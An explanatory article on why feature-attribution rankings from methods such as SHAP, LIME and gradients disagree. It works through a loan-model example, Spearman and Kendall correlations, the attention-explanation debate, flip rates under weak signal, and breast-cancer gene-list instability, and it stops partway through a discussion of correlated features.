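# Unstable Feature-Attribution Rankings under Weak Signal, and What Low Agreement between Explanation Methods Means

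## Feature attributions, their rankings and the Spearman correlation

A feature attribution is a number that expresses how much one input, or feature, of a predictive model contributes to the model's output. Data scientists use attributions when a model, such as a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, is too complicated to understand directly. The procedures that compute attributions are called explanation methods, and common ones include SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and gradient-based methods. Most people read the scores as a ranking, with the most important feature at the top. Two methods often rank the features of the same model differently. The Spearman correlation is a standard measure of how closely two rankings agree, and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

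### A loan model with five features

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model that uses salary, credit score, existing debt, years in the current job and loan size. The model is a weighted sum of these features. The average applicant scores 60 points, and one applicant scores 61. Explaining that applicant's score means working out how much each feature contributed to the one-point difference.

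For a weighted sum there is an exact rule, provided the features vary independently of one another (real salaries and credit scores do not quite, but the assumption keeps the example simple). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, give it as

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $w_i$ its weight in the model, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $E[x_i]$ the average value. The applicant earns 65 thousand against an average of 50 thousand, and each thousand adds 0.4 points, so salary contributes +6.0.

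| Feature | Weight | Average applicant | This applicant | Local attribution | Local rank | Global attribution | Global rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary (thousands) | +0.4 | 50 | 65 | +6.0 | 1 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Credit score (points) | +0.1 | 680 | 630 | −5.0 | 2 | 7.0 | 1 |
| Debt (thousands) | −0.5 | 12 | 20 | −4.0 | 3 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Years in job | +0.6 | 6 | 11 | +3.0 | 4 | 1.5 | 5 |
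| Loan size (thousands) | −0.25 | 16 | 12 | +1.0 | 5 | 2.0 | 4 |

The local attributions apply only to this prediction. They add up to +1, the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The ranking orders them by absolute value, so the credit score, with an attribution of −5, comes second.

A global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The table uses a common method, which averages the absolute values of the local attributions over all applicants. Credit score then ranks first, because the typical applicant's score is 70 points from the average, while this applicant's is only 50. Years in the job falls to last place, because few people are as far from the average as someone with eleven years. Both columns are correct, even though they rank the features differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which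 introduced LIME, that a feature that matters globally may not matter for a given case, and vice versa.

Practitioners have a reason to compare ranks rather than scores. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME reports the coefficients of a small linear model, whereas SHAP values are shares of a prediction. Of the 25, 18 paid close attention to the order of the top features, and 16 to the order of particular features that interested them. One interviewee often checks whether salary outranks credit score in loan approvals, the same pair that changes places in the table, and counts it as a disagreement if two explanations rank the two in opposite orders.

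### How the methods arrive at a score

SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features to the prediction one at a time, notes how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and averages that change over every possible order of arrival. In symbols, with $d$ features in a set $N$ and $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known,

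$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Five features have 32 subsets, so a computer can evaluate them all, but the number doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, therefore evaluates a random selection of subsets and fits the scores by weighted regression. Another estimator draws random orders in which to add the features, and the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the number of draws. Tree SHAP needs no such sampling because the structure of decision trees allows an exact calculation. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a reference dataset, which is often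 a random draw and so a second, less visible source of randomness.

LIME explains one prediction by approximating the model near the applicant in question. It generates random variations of the applicant, scores each one with the model, gives more weight to those close to the original, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients are the attributions. Sampling is therefore part of the method, not just a shortcut for large problems. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant points get little weight. Later researchers have been less confident. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* treats the sampling as a source of statistical uncertainty in its own right. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) call LIME unstable by design, because each run draws new points and can return coefficients that differ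 in size or even in sign.

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one column of the data is shuffled at random, so that each applicant receives somebody else's salary, for example. The drop in performance is the feature's global attribution, which describes the model's accuracy across the data rather than a single prediction. The widely used Python implementation described in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* guide repeats the shuffle several times and averages the drops. Repeating the shuffle also shows how much the result varies. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines a similar measure, "model reliance", as the ratio of the model's loss after shuffling to its original loss, so a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. For a single model, the ratio and the difference in loss give the same ranking because both use the same original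 loss.

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. In a weighted sum, that rate is the feature's weight, so the plain gradient would rank years in the job first in the loan model and credit score last, because one point of credit score is a much smaller step than one year. Gradient × input multiplies the rate by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the rate along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies by the difference between the feature's two values. With the average applicant as the reference, it reproduces the local column of the table exactly. Once the user has fixed the reference, none of these three methods uses random numbers, but SmoothGrad does, because it repeatedly adds random noise to the input and averages the resulting gradients.

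### Comparing two rankings

Charles Spearman proposed the coefficient in 1904. For $n$ features without ties, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. Then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The local ranks in the loan table are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the global ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares sum to 4. With five features the denominator is 5 × 24 = 120, so $\rho$ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The short formula doesn't hold if some features tie, but MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient* defines $\rho$ as the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which still holds with ties.

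Squaring the rank differences makes one large shift lower the coefficient more than several small shifts that add up to the same distance. Where in the ranking a shift occurs makes no difference. In a ranking of five features, the coefficient falls by 0.1 whether salary and credit score swap first and second place or years in the job and loan size swap fourth and fifth, although a loan officer would care far more about the first swap.

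*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) defines Kendall's tau as the probability that two rankings order a pair the same way minus the probability that they order it oppositely. Tau is 0.6 here, since the rankings order eight of the ten pairs the same way and two oppositely. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two rankings have in common. In the loan example, it is 100% for the top two and 75% for the top four.

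### Weak signal and the sources of variation

The phrase "weak signal" has two senses, and they need separate names.

Prediction may be poor because the features carry little information about the outcome, so that even a well-built model forecasts repayment only slightly better than chance. The scikit-learn documentation recommends checking a model's performance on held-out data before computing importances, because a feature that matters little to a bad model could matter a great deal to a good one.

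In the other sense, the signal is weak when the attribution gap, the difference between the true attributions of two features, is small compared with the noise in the scores. In the same guide's regression on data from diabetes patients, a blood measurement has an importance of 0.204 and body mass index 0.176, with standard deviations of about 0.05 across thirty shuffles. If the gap is 0.028 and the noise in the two scores is independent and roughly normal, a single shuffle of each feature would put them in the wrong order about one time in three. Averaging over thirty shuffles reduces the noise, so the order would be wrong between one and two times in a hundred.

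A model's accuracy doesn't determine whether its feature ranking is stable. A bank's model might predict repayment almost perfectly while salary and credit score contribute nearly equal amounts, so a small change could reverse their order. Another model might predict badly but get nearly all of its limited accuracy from salary, in which case salary would rank first every time.

Noise in attributions has three sources:

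- Explainer noise is the variation that appears when someone reruns the same method on the same model and input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) studies this kind in LIME. The exact rule for the loan model has none.
- Training noise appears when someone retrains the model on the same data with another random seed. The seed sets a neural network's starting weights, for example, or the random draws that shape each tree in a forest. A weighted sum fitted by ordinary least squares normally has one best solution and so no training noise.
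- Sample noise appears when someone trains the model on a new sample from the same population. The loan model does have this kind. Had another batch of past customers produced a salary weight of 0.32 instead of 0.4, this applicant's salary would contribute 4.8 points and drop below credit score.

Which of the three sources of variation matters depends on what the user wants to know. An auditor examining the model the bank runs needs to consider only explainer noise. An economist who wants to learn what drives repayment among borrowers in general has to consider all three. Research on disagreement has mostly taken the auditor's position. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), which looks at many models that fit the same data, notes that earlier studies compared methods on a single model or very few.

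### A correlation of 0.3

Suppose the bank replaces its weighted sum with a neural network, runs two explanation methods on one applicant, and finds a Spearman correlation of 0.3. With five features, one method could give ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other 4, 2, 1, 3, 5. Salary drops from first place to fourth, debt rises from third to first, and four of the ten pairs change order. If the bank has to tell a refused applicant the main reason, it would be salary according to the first method and debt according to the second.

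Such a figure is not unusual. Krishna and colleagues report correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and other methods on a neural network that sorts news articles by topic, even though they ran the sampling methods either to convergence or with far more samples than earlier work recommended. On photographs, the correlation between Kernel SHAP and LIME reached 0.90.

The correlation of 0.3 has three possible explanations. The first is that at least one of the methods is faulty, meaning that it doesn't measure what its users think it measures, even after its sampling noise is averaged away. The second is that the signal is weak. The true attributions are then so close together that noise determines their order, and running either method again might produce a different ranking. The third is that both methods work as intended but rank the features differently because they measure different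 things, as the local and global columns of the loan table do.

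## The view that low agreement counts against a method

Disagreement between two explanation methods proves that at least one is faulty if both are meant to compute the same quantity and their sampling noise is negligible. Suppose two programs are meant to compute Shapley values for the bank's neural network. They explain the same applicant, fill in missing features from the same reference data, and have run long enough to make sampling noise negligible. One ranks salary first and the other ranks debt first. Only one set of Shapley values exists for this setup, so at least one program is computing something else. A method's target quantity is what it would output if its sampling noise averaged out completely, and two methods with different target quantities can't both be measuring the same thing.

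The argument doesn't reveal which program is at fault. It also fails if the programs set out to measure different things, or if either is still noisy. Where it applies, though, it limits how accurate the two methods can be. If their rankings correlate with the true ranking at $r_A$ and $r_B$, then their correlation with each other must satisfy

$$\rho_{AB} \ge r_A r_B - \sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}$$

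Two methods that each correlate at 0.9 with the true ranking must therefore correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. If the bank's two methods correlate at only 0.3, at least one of them correlates with the true ranking at 0.81 or less. The 0.81 figure assumes the most generous case, in which the two methods err in opposite directions. If their errors are unrelated, $\rho_{AB}$ is the product of $r_A$ and $r_B$, and two equally good methods would each correlate with the true ranking at about 0.55.

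High agreement sets no such limit. Two methods can correlate perfectly with each other and not at all with the true ranking.

### The attention debate

In 2019, researchers in natural language processing argued over this kind of evidence in a dispute about attention, a component of many neural networks that read text. Attention gives each word a weight, and the network bases its prediction on a weighted combination of its internal representations of the words. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap and treated the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the prediction.

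Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the weights agreed with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads a text word by word in both directions. They trained it on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and question-answering tasks.

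The correlations were weak, and no dataset had a mean tau above 0.47. On IMDB film reviews, the mean was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.3 between attention and leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts, both means were around 0.1. Attention and gradients agreed much better in a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, with means from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's word representations caused the weak correlations. Each representation also contains information from the surrounding words by the time attention weights it, so the weight doesn't apply to that word alone.

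They also considered whether noise could explain the result, since a long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is more or less arbitrary. They replied that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet those two generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. This reply is good if irrelevant words add equal noise to all three measures, but weaker if most words have nearly identical attention weights, because attention would then have the noisiest ranking.

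The choice of gradient also matters. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing it, so their gradient scores leave out any effect a word has by changing the attention. They defended this as the natural way to test a heatmap, and noted that leave-one-out scores, which don't have this complication, gave similar results. They did not treat either measure as the truth, and they called how strong the correlation should be "admittedly subjective".

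A second set of experiments changed the attention weights directly. Shuffling them often barely altered the output, and a computer search often found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the predicted score stayed at 0.01.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) directed their reply at these later experiments and did not dispute the correlation results, which they called "convincing". They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. They also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false.

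Two of the tests they proposed also help interpret the correlations, although they didn't use the tests for this. In the first, they forced the network to give every word equal weight. On the newsgroup posts, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention contributes almost nothing there, so the very low correlation on that dataset is poor evidence about networks that do need attention.

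In the second test, they gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. In detecting diabetes from discharge summaries, that network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights. The BiLSTM's weights evidently carry information about which words matter, so their weak correlation with the gradients on this dataset (a mean tau of only 0.38 to 0.47) did not show that they were useless.

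Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed part of the original claim. On some datasets, they succeeded in training whole networks to imitate the original network's predictions with different attention. The argument went on for years. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments, and takes a mathematical approach instead. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) rejected later formal arguments against attention and defended it because of its causal role in producing the output, which is a different standard from agreement with other methods.

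### Disagreement among the established methods

Jain and Wallace used established methods to judge a newer kind of explanation. Krishna and colleagues asked how well the established methods agree with each other. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four datasets: records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS risk-scoring system, German credit applications, news articles and photographs.

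They derived six measures of agreement from their interviews with data scientists. The table shows each measure for the bank's two rankings with a correlation of 0.3, using the top three features where a measure needs a cut-off. The values also depend on the assumption that the two methods give credit score opposite signs and debt the same sign.

| Measure | What it records | Bank example |
|---|---|---|
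| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that the methods have in common | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common, in the same position and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over the chosen features | 0.3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.6 |

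The same pair of explanations can score from 0 to 0.67 depending on the measure of agreement, so a report of "low agreement" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

Ten of the fifteen pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants when explaining a neural network on COMPAS, which has seven features. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which has twenty features, and stronger again on news text, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored image regions or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, agreed closely, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

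Explainer noise probably didn't cause most of this disagreement. For COMPAS, the researchers evaluated all 128 subsets of the seven features, so their Kernel SHAP values were exact, and they ran the other sampling methods to convergence. That meets one condition of the argument against faulty methods. The argument also requires a shared target quantity, but the six methods aren't all meant to measure the same thing.

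Krishna and colleagues nevertheless suggested an explanation close to the view that some methods are faulty. Disagreement tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, and they proposed that complex models make it harder for any method to find "the true explanation", so that different methods arrive at different false ones. Their own results limit how much this can explain. On COMPAS, the plain gradient and gradient × input disagreed strongly on both models where they could be run, the neural network and logistic regression. For logistic regression both calculations are exact, so neither result is a failed approximation of the other.

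The study also recorded how 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry, chose between explanation methods. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant on whom the two agreed most, but participants still judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient × input in 7.0%. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

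Participants seem to have judged methods more by reputation than by output. Integrated Gradients was among the four most favoured methods, usually because participants thought its paper was better, and gradient × input came last. Yet the two methods consistently produced similar rankings on COMPAS.

Fourteen participants said they had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used other measures, such as a test of how faithfully an explanation reflects the model.

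### The case against agreement as a test

By then, agreement had become a standard for new methods. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, describe several papers that presented a higher correlation with existing methods as evidence of a better explanation. They doubted that any existing method was fit to serve as the standard, and tested attention alongside LIME, Integrated Gradients and three relatives:

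- DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations for the actual input with those for a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP approximates Shapley values with a procedure based on Integrated Gradients.
- Deep-SHAP approximates Shapley values with a procedure based on DeepLIFT.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues explained the predictions of two models on 500 texts from each of five datasets. The models were the BiLSTM from the attention debate and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Transformers combine information from all the words in every layer. Two datasets contained single texts with a positive or negative sentiment. The other three contained pairs, and the model had to judge whether one sentence implied the other or whether two questions were duplicates. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) gives the full results, some of which appear below as mean values of Kendall's tau. The paper reports similar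 results with Spearman correlations.

| Methods compared | BiLSTM, single sentences | BiLSTM, sentence pairs | DistilBERT, single sentences | DistilBERT, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

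The single sentences come from the SST-2 film reviews and the pairs from SNLI. Across all five datasets, the average tau between methods other than attention was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Attention's average tau with those methods was about 0.17 for both models, so on DistilBERT it agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with one another.

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate explanations. They offered three main reasons, and these differ in strength.

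If the established methods don't agree among themselves, it is unreasonable to require a new one to agree with them. This limited point is sound, and it greatly weakens the evidence from the 2019 correlations. In the earlier paper, Neely and colleagues also argued that anyone who accepted agreement as a test would have to conclude that at most one of the methods comes near the ideal explanation of DistilBERT. The limit given above for Spearman's coefficient supports this, since it also holds for tau. If every pair of methods had a tau of 0.11, only one method could have a tau above about 0.75 with any single ideal ranking. They took the conclusion as a reason to reject the test, but it may be true, since transformers are hard to explain and several methods could fail on them at once.

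Their next reason was that similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. For one sentence comparing a film to an insurance commercial, six heatmaps highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average tau was 0.01. Because tau counts every word and even the full stop, it can be low even when the methods agree on the few words a reader would notice. This objection applies to computing tau over the whole text, not to comparing methods. Krishna and colleagues found plenty of disagreement with measures restricted to the top features.

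Lastly, Neely and colleagues questioned whether a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, it is unclear which word is more important, and several rankings may be equally faithful to the model. In such cases, methods can disagree without any of them being wrong.

That defence doesn't cover Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Both are meant to approximate Shapley values, but when they explained the same DistilBERT predictions, their tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. Neely and colleagues found this surprising, but argued that it only means users can't assume the two are interchangeable, not that either is wrong. If both methods target the same quantity, however, at least one approximates it poorly on this model. Noise may explain some of the disagreement. Grad-SHAP samples random points along the path that Integrated Gradients follows in regular steps,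 so with the same reference and enough samples, these two methods should give nearly the same results. Their tau on DistilBERT was only 0.39 to 0.55, which suggests that Grad-SHAP's ranking was still noisy. A firm conclusion about the two SHAP methods would require more samples or a correction for the noise.

### Agreement that comes from a shared error

The opposite inference, from high agreement to correctness, has a different weakness. Two methods may agree because they make the same mistake.

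In the loan model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns the same numbers as the plain gradient, and the two rankings have a correlation of 1. Both rank years in the job first and credit score last. Their correlation with the exact local attributions is −0.2. If the bank also ran SHAP and trusted the majority, it would discard the only method of the three that measures each feature's contribution to the applicant's score, which is what the bank wants to know. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, but it would be wrong to read it as a contribution to the score.

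The same can happen with approximate methods. Suppose each method's score is the sum of the true attribution, an error that both methods share, and an error of its own, with variances $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. If the three parts are independent, the scores of the two methods have a Pearson correlation of

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Two methods can agree closely because they share an error. If the true attributions have variance 1, the shared error has variance 4, each method's separate error has variance 0.5, and these components are uncorrelated, the correlation between the methods is 0.91, although each method's correlation with the true attributions is only 0.43.

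Many explanation methods are closely related, so shared errors are a practical concern. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients when the differences from the reference are small, and that layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient × input for some networks. The pairs that agreed consistently on COMPAS, the gradient with SmoothGrad and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, are also closely related, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from either method alone.

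Developers can even increase agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different explanation methods agree more about its predictions. The methods themselves stay the same, so the higher correlation can't mean that they have become more accurate.

### A consistency score from 2026

Researchers still use agreement as a sign of quality. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) built a system to explain large neural networks that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It applies six explanation methods, ranks the recording channels by importance, and averages the Spearman correlations over all pairs of methods. Ma and Wang call this average a supplementary measure of robustness, and take a high value as a sign that the conclusions don't depend on the choice of method. In the loan example, the gradient and SmoothGrad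 would each get 0.4 on the same kind of score, and SHAP would get −0.2.

Their system also includes an independent test. It masks one channel at a time, records how much the model's output falls, and correlates those falls with the attributions. For a model called CBraMod, the two kinds of evidence point the same way. On abnormal recordings, five of the six methods had an average correlation of 0.87 with the others and scored at least 0.95 on the masking test. For another model, BIOT, they conflict:

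| Method (BIOT, abnormal recordings) | Average correlation with other methods | Correlation with masking test |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-SHAP | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| LIME | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| SHAP | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Occlusion | 0.33 | 0.76 |

The four methods that agree best have masking scores that do not differ significantly from zero. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and measures the change in output, agrees least and scores highest. The masking test works in much the same way, which may partly explain occlusion's high score. However, occlusion scored −0.41 on normal recordings with the same model.

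Ma and Wang suggest that BIOT's generally low scores may reflect how well it learned the task, since no method can recover a spatial pattern that the model never learned. They use the masking test to choose a method when the methods disagree, but the BIOT results are a reason to use it when the methods agree as well.

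## The view that low agreement reflects weak signal

Two sound methods can produce rankings that barely correlate if random error determines much of the order. On this view, the bank's correlation of 0.3 comes from the data and the model rather than a fault in either method, and a better method would not raise it. Noise can explain more of the disagreement the more often it reverses the order of two features, and a short calculation can estimate how much.

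### The flip rate

Suppose a data scientist computes the attributions of two features many times, and the results vary because of noise from the explainer, training or sample. Let $\delta$ be the first feature's attribution minus the second's in one run. Across runs, $\delta$ has a standard deviation $s$ and a mean $D$, which equals the attribution gap if the noise averages to zero. If $D$ is positive, the first feature has the higher attribution on average, and a run reverses the order when $\delta$ is negative.

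If $\delta$ is roughly normal, then $(\delta - D)/s$ follows the standard normal distribution, and a flip occurs when this quantity is below $-D/s$. The flip rate is therefore

$$P(\delta < 0) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$. With no gap at all, the flip rate is 50%. It is 16% when the gap equals the noise and about 2% when the gap is twice the noise. The earlier estimate that a single shuffle would misorder two features of the diabetes data about one time in three came from this formula.

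The noise $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores. If the scores have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and covariance $c$, then $s^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c$. Flips are more likely when errors raise one score and lower the other, because errors that raise both scores cancel in the difference.

The flip rate $p$ is the probability that a single run orders a pair of features differently from the average order. Two independent runs disagree about the pair when exactly one of them flips, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. A flip rate of 10% therefore means that two runs disagree 18% of the time. Some papers use "flip rate" for the rate of disagreement between two runs, so readers need to check which quantity a paper reports.

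### A regression with two weak features

Suppose a linear regression has two independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their true coefficients are 0.10 and 0.05, and the noise in the outcome has variance 1, so together the features explain only about 1.2% of the outcome's variance. Because the features are on the same scale, their coefficients can serve as global attributions.

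Ordinary least squares estimates each coefficient with a variance of about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases. The two errors are independent, so the difference between the estimates has variance $2/n$. With 200 cases, $s$ is 0.10 and the gap is 0.05, which gives a ratio of 0.5 and a flip rate of 31%. With 2,000 cases, $s$ falls to 0.032 and the flip rate to 6%. All of this is sample noise. (With 200 cases, a ranking by absolute size does slightly worse, at 33%, because an estimate with the wrong sign can still be large.)

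Correlation between the features increases the noise. If they correlate at $r$, each estimate has variance $1/(n(1-r^2))$ and their covariance is $-r/(n(1-r^2))$. The difference then has variance

$$s^2 = \frac{2}{n(1-r)}$$

When two features rise and fall together, a sample gives a good estimate of their combined effect but a poor one of how it divides between them, because a sample that overestimates one coefficient tends to underestimate the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference between the coefficients is ten times as large as it would be if the features were uncorrelated, so it takes ten times as many cases to get the same flip rate.

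| Cases | Correlation between features | Noise $s$ | Ratio $D/s$ | Flip rate | Two samples disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 31% | 43% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.032 | 1.58 | 6% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 31% | 43% |
| 20,000 | 0.9 | 0.032 | 1.58 | 6% | 11% |

If the coefficients had been 1.00 and 0.95, the two independent features would have explained 66% of the variance, but the gap would still be 0.05 and the flip rate with 200 cases would still be 31%. Poor prediction matters only indirectly, because features that explain little all have small coefficients, which leaves little room for large gaps between them.

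The same arithmetic applies to a whole ranking, such as one of five independent features with coefficients of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58, which together explain 59% of the variance. Summing $2p(1-p)$ over the ten pairs gives the expected number of pairs that two independent samples will order differently, and hence the expected Kendall's tau.

| Cases in each sample | Pairs in opposite order, of ten | Expected tau |
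|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.96 |

With 200 cases, then, a correct method barely agrees with itself from one sample to the next, even though the model predicts well.

### Breast-cancer gene lists

Cancer researchers encountered this problem more than a decade before SHAP existed. In the early 2000s, several groups measured the activity of thousands of genes in breast tumours and published lists of genes that predicted survival. The lists predicted well but had little in common. A list of 456 genes and another list of 231 genes shared only 17. The groups had studied different patients and used different laboratory methods and analyses, and any of these differences could have explained the mismatch.

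In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) removed these differences by applying one method to one dataset of 96 patients and 5,852 genes. The method ranks genes by how strongly their activity correlates with whether a patient stayed free of metastases for five years, and keeps the top 70. When they repeatedly selected 77 of the 96 patients, any two selections had at least 58 patients in common, but two of the resulting lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When they drew patients with replacement, which better imitates independent samples, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Two random lists would share fewer than one gene on average, so the ranking contained some information, but too little to determine the list.

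They traced the instability to three properties of the data: many genes correlated with survival (1,234 of them, at an expected false-discovery rate of 10%), the correlations differed little from one another, and they fluctuated strongly between groups of patients. With 77 patients, the noise in a correlation was about 0.1. The leading genes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, three to five times the noise, so most of the associations were probably real. But even if only 70 genes were spread evenly over that range, neighbours would differ by 0.003, far less than the noise, and with independent errors the flip rate for a neighbouring pair would be 49%. The study therefore had enough patients to detect that these genes were related to survival, but too few to rank them.

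A high rank also had little practical value. Ein-Dor and colleagues built further classifiers from lower-ranked groups of 70 genes, and seven predicted as well as the top 70, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770. When they repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the patients, at least one lower group did at least as well as the top group in more than 70% of the divisions. They concluded that the top 70 should not be treated as the main candidates for new cancer drugs.

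In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) estimated how much data a stable list would require. They modelled each gene as having a fixed true correlation with the outcome, measured with noise that shrinks as the number of patients grows. They estimated that it would take several thousand patients for two lists to typically overlap by 50%. In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) combined eight breast-cancer datasets into one of 1,372 samples. Even when each list was based on 600 samples, the average overlap was only 16.6%. Yet lists with mostly different genes could still make very similar predictions. With 300 samples, different lists gave the same predicted outcome in up to 94.6% of cases.

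These scores are correlations with an outcome, not attributions from a trained model, but sample noise affects both kinds of ranking in the same way. Such noise can explain why the lists differed even if the ranking method had no fault.

### Correlated features and the impossibility theorem

More patients would eventually settle the order of two genes with different true correlations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, make a stronger claim about correlated features, namely that no ranking of them can have three desirable properties at once:

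- A faithful ranking places salary above credit score whenever the model in question gives salary the larger attribution.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- A complete ranking decides every pair and leaves no ties.

To prove this, suppose that training can produce one model in which salary has the larger attribution and another in which credit score does. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say salary above credit score. If the ranking is stable, it has the same order for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model puts credit score above salary, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts credit score above salary, so a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once.

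The proof is valid, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two such models exist. They acknowledge in an appendix that a single fixed ranking obviously can't match conflicting models. Their work on when training produces conflicting models is more informative.

Their answer starts from two features that are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the features' roles in a trained model gives another model with the same expected accuracy but with the two attributions exchanged. A random training procedure that treats the features alike should therefore rank each one first half the time. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the remaining errors. The feature that the first tree happens to use gets credit for most of the information the two share, and the other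 gets credit only for what is left.

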